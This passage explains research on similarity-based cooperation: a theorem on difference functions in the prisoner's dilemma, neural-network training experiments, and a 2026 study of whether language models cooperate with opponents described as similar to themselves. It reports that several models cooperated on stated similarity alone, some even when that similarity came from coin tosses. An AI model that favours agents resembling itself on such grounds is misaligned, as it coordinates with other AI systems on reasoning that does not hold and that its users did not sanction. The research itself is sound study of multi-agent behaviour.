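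Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable difference function can support any outcome in which both players get at least what they could guarantee themselves, including lopsided ones. For example, if each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and a lone defector gets 3, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time, for average payoffs of 1.33 and 2.33. The proof in effect builds the desired outcome into the difference function, which returns 0 if the players submit exactly the intended pair of policies and 1 otherwise. For the lopsided outcome, the function therefore returns 0 for two different policies and 1 for two copies of the same policy.

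A second theorem rules out such functions. It requires that the function treat the players symmetrically, that no other policy look closer than a copy, and that a player can always look as different as possible, whatever it plays. Under these conditions, in games like the prisoner's dilemma, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium where no other outcome would help one player without hurting the other. The conditions are plausible for any measure of difference, but many functions meet them.

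The experiments used neural networks as policies in a more complex version of the game, where players could cooperate partially. The difference between two networks was measured as the average distance between their outputs, plus noise. Mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. When the networks took turns learning the best response to each other, all 26 runs ended close to mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. The networks cooperated almost fully after this first stage and then unlearned some of it. Of the 28 runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 was about −2.77. So cooperative equilibria exist and ordinary training can partly preserve them, but only after suitable initial training.

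All this takes the difference function as given. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. They told each of nine language models that it was playing the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with a stated similarity of 0% to 100%. Six of the models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. The exact similarity levels at which models switched are uncertain because each decision was sampled only ten times.

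Kundu and colleagues then computed similarities from the models' answers to existing tests and let the models play each other. The models recovered about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation when the scores were based on agreement about moral choices or personality questions, but almost none when the scores were based on agreement about very hard exam questions. When the models instead read each other's exam answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they recovered about 62%. For the same models and exam questions, whether the models cooperated depended largely on how similarity was measured.

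The measure that would justify cooperation is much narrower than any of these. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 2 to the agent, mutual defection 1, and cooperating with a defector 0. Let b be the probability that the opponent would switch from defecting to cooperating along with the agent. If the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the opponent's, switching has an expected value of 2b instead of 1, so it is better when b is above one half. Agreement on exam questions is weak evidence about b, and agreement between random coin tosses is no evidence at all. Yet Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated when the stated similarity came from coin tosses or dice rolls.
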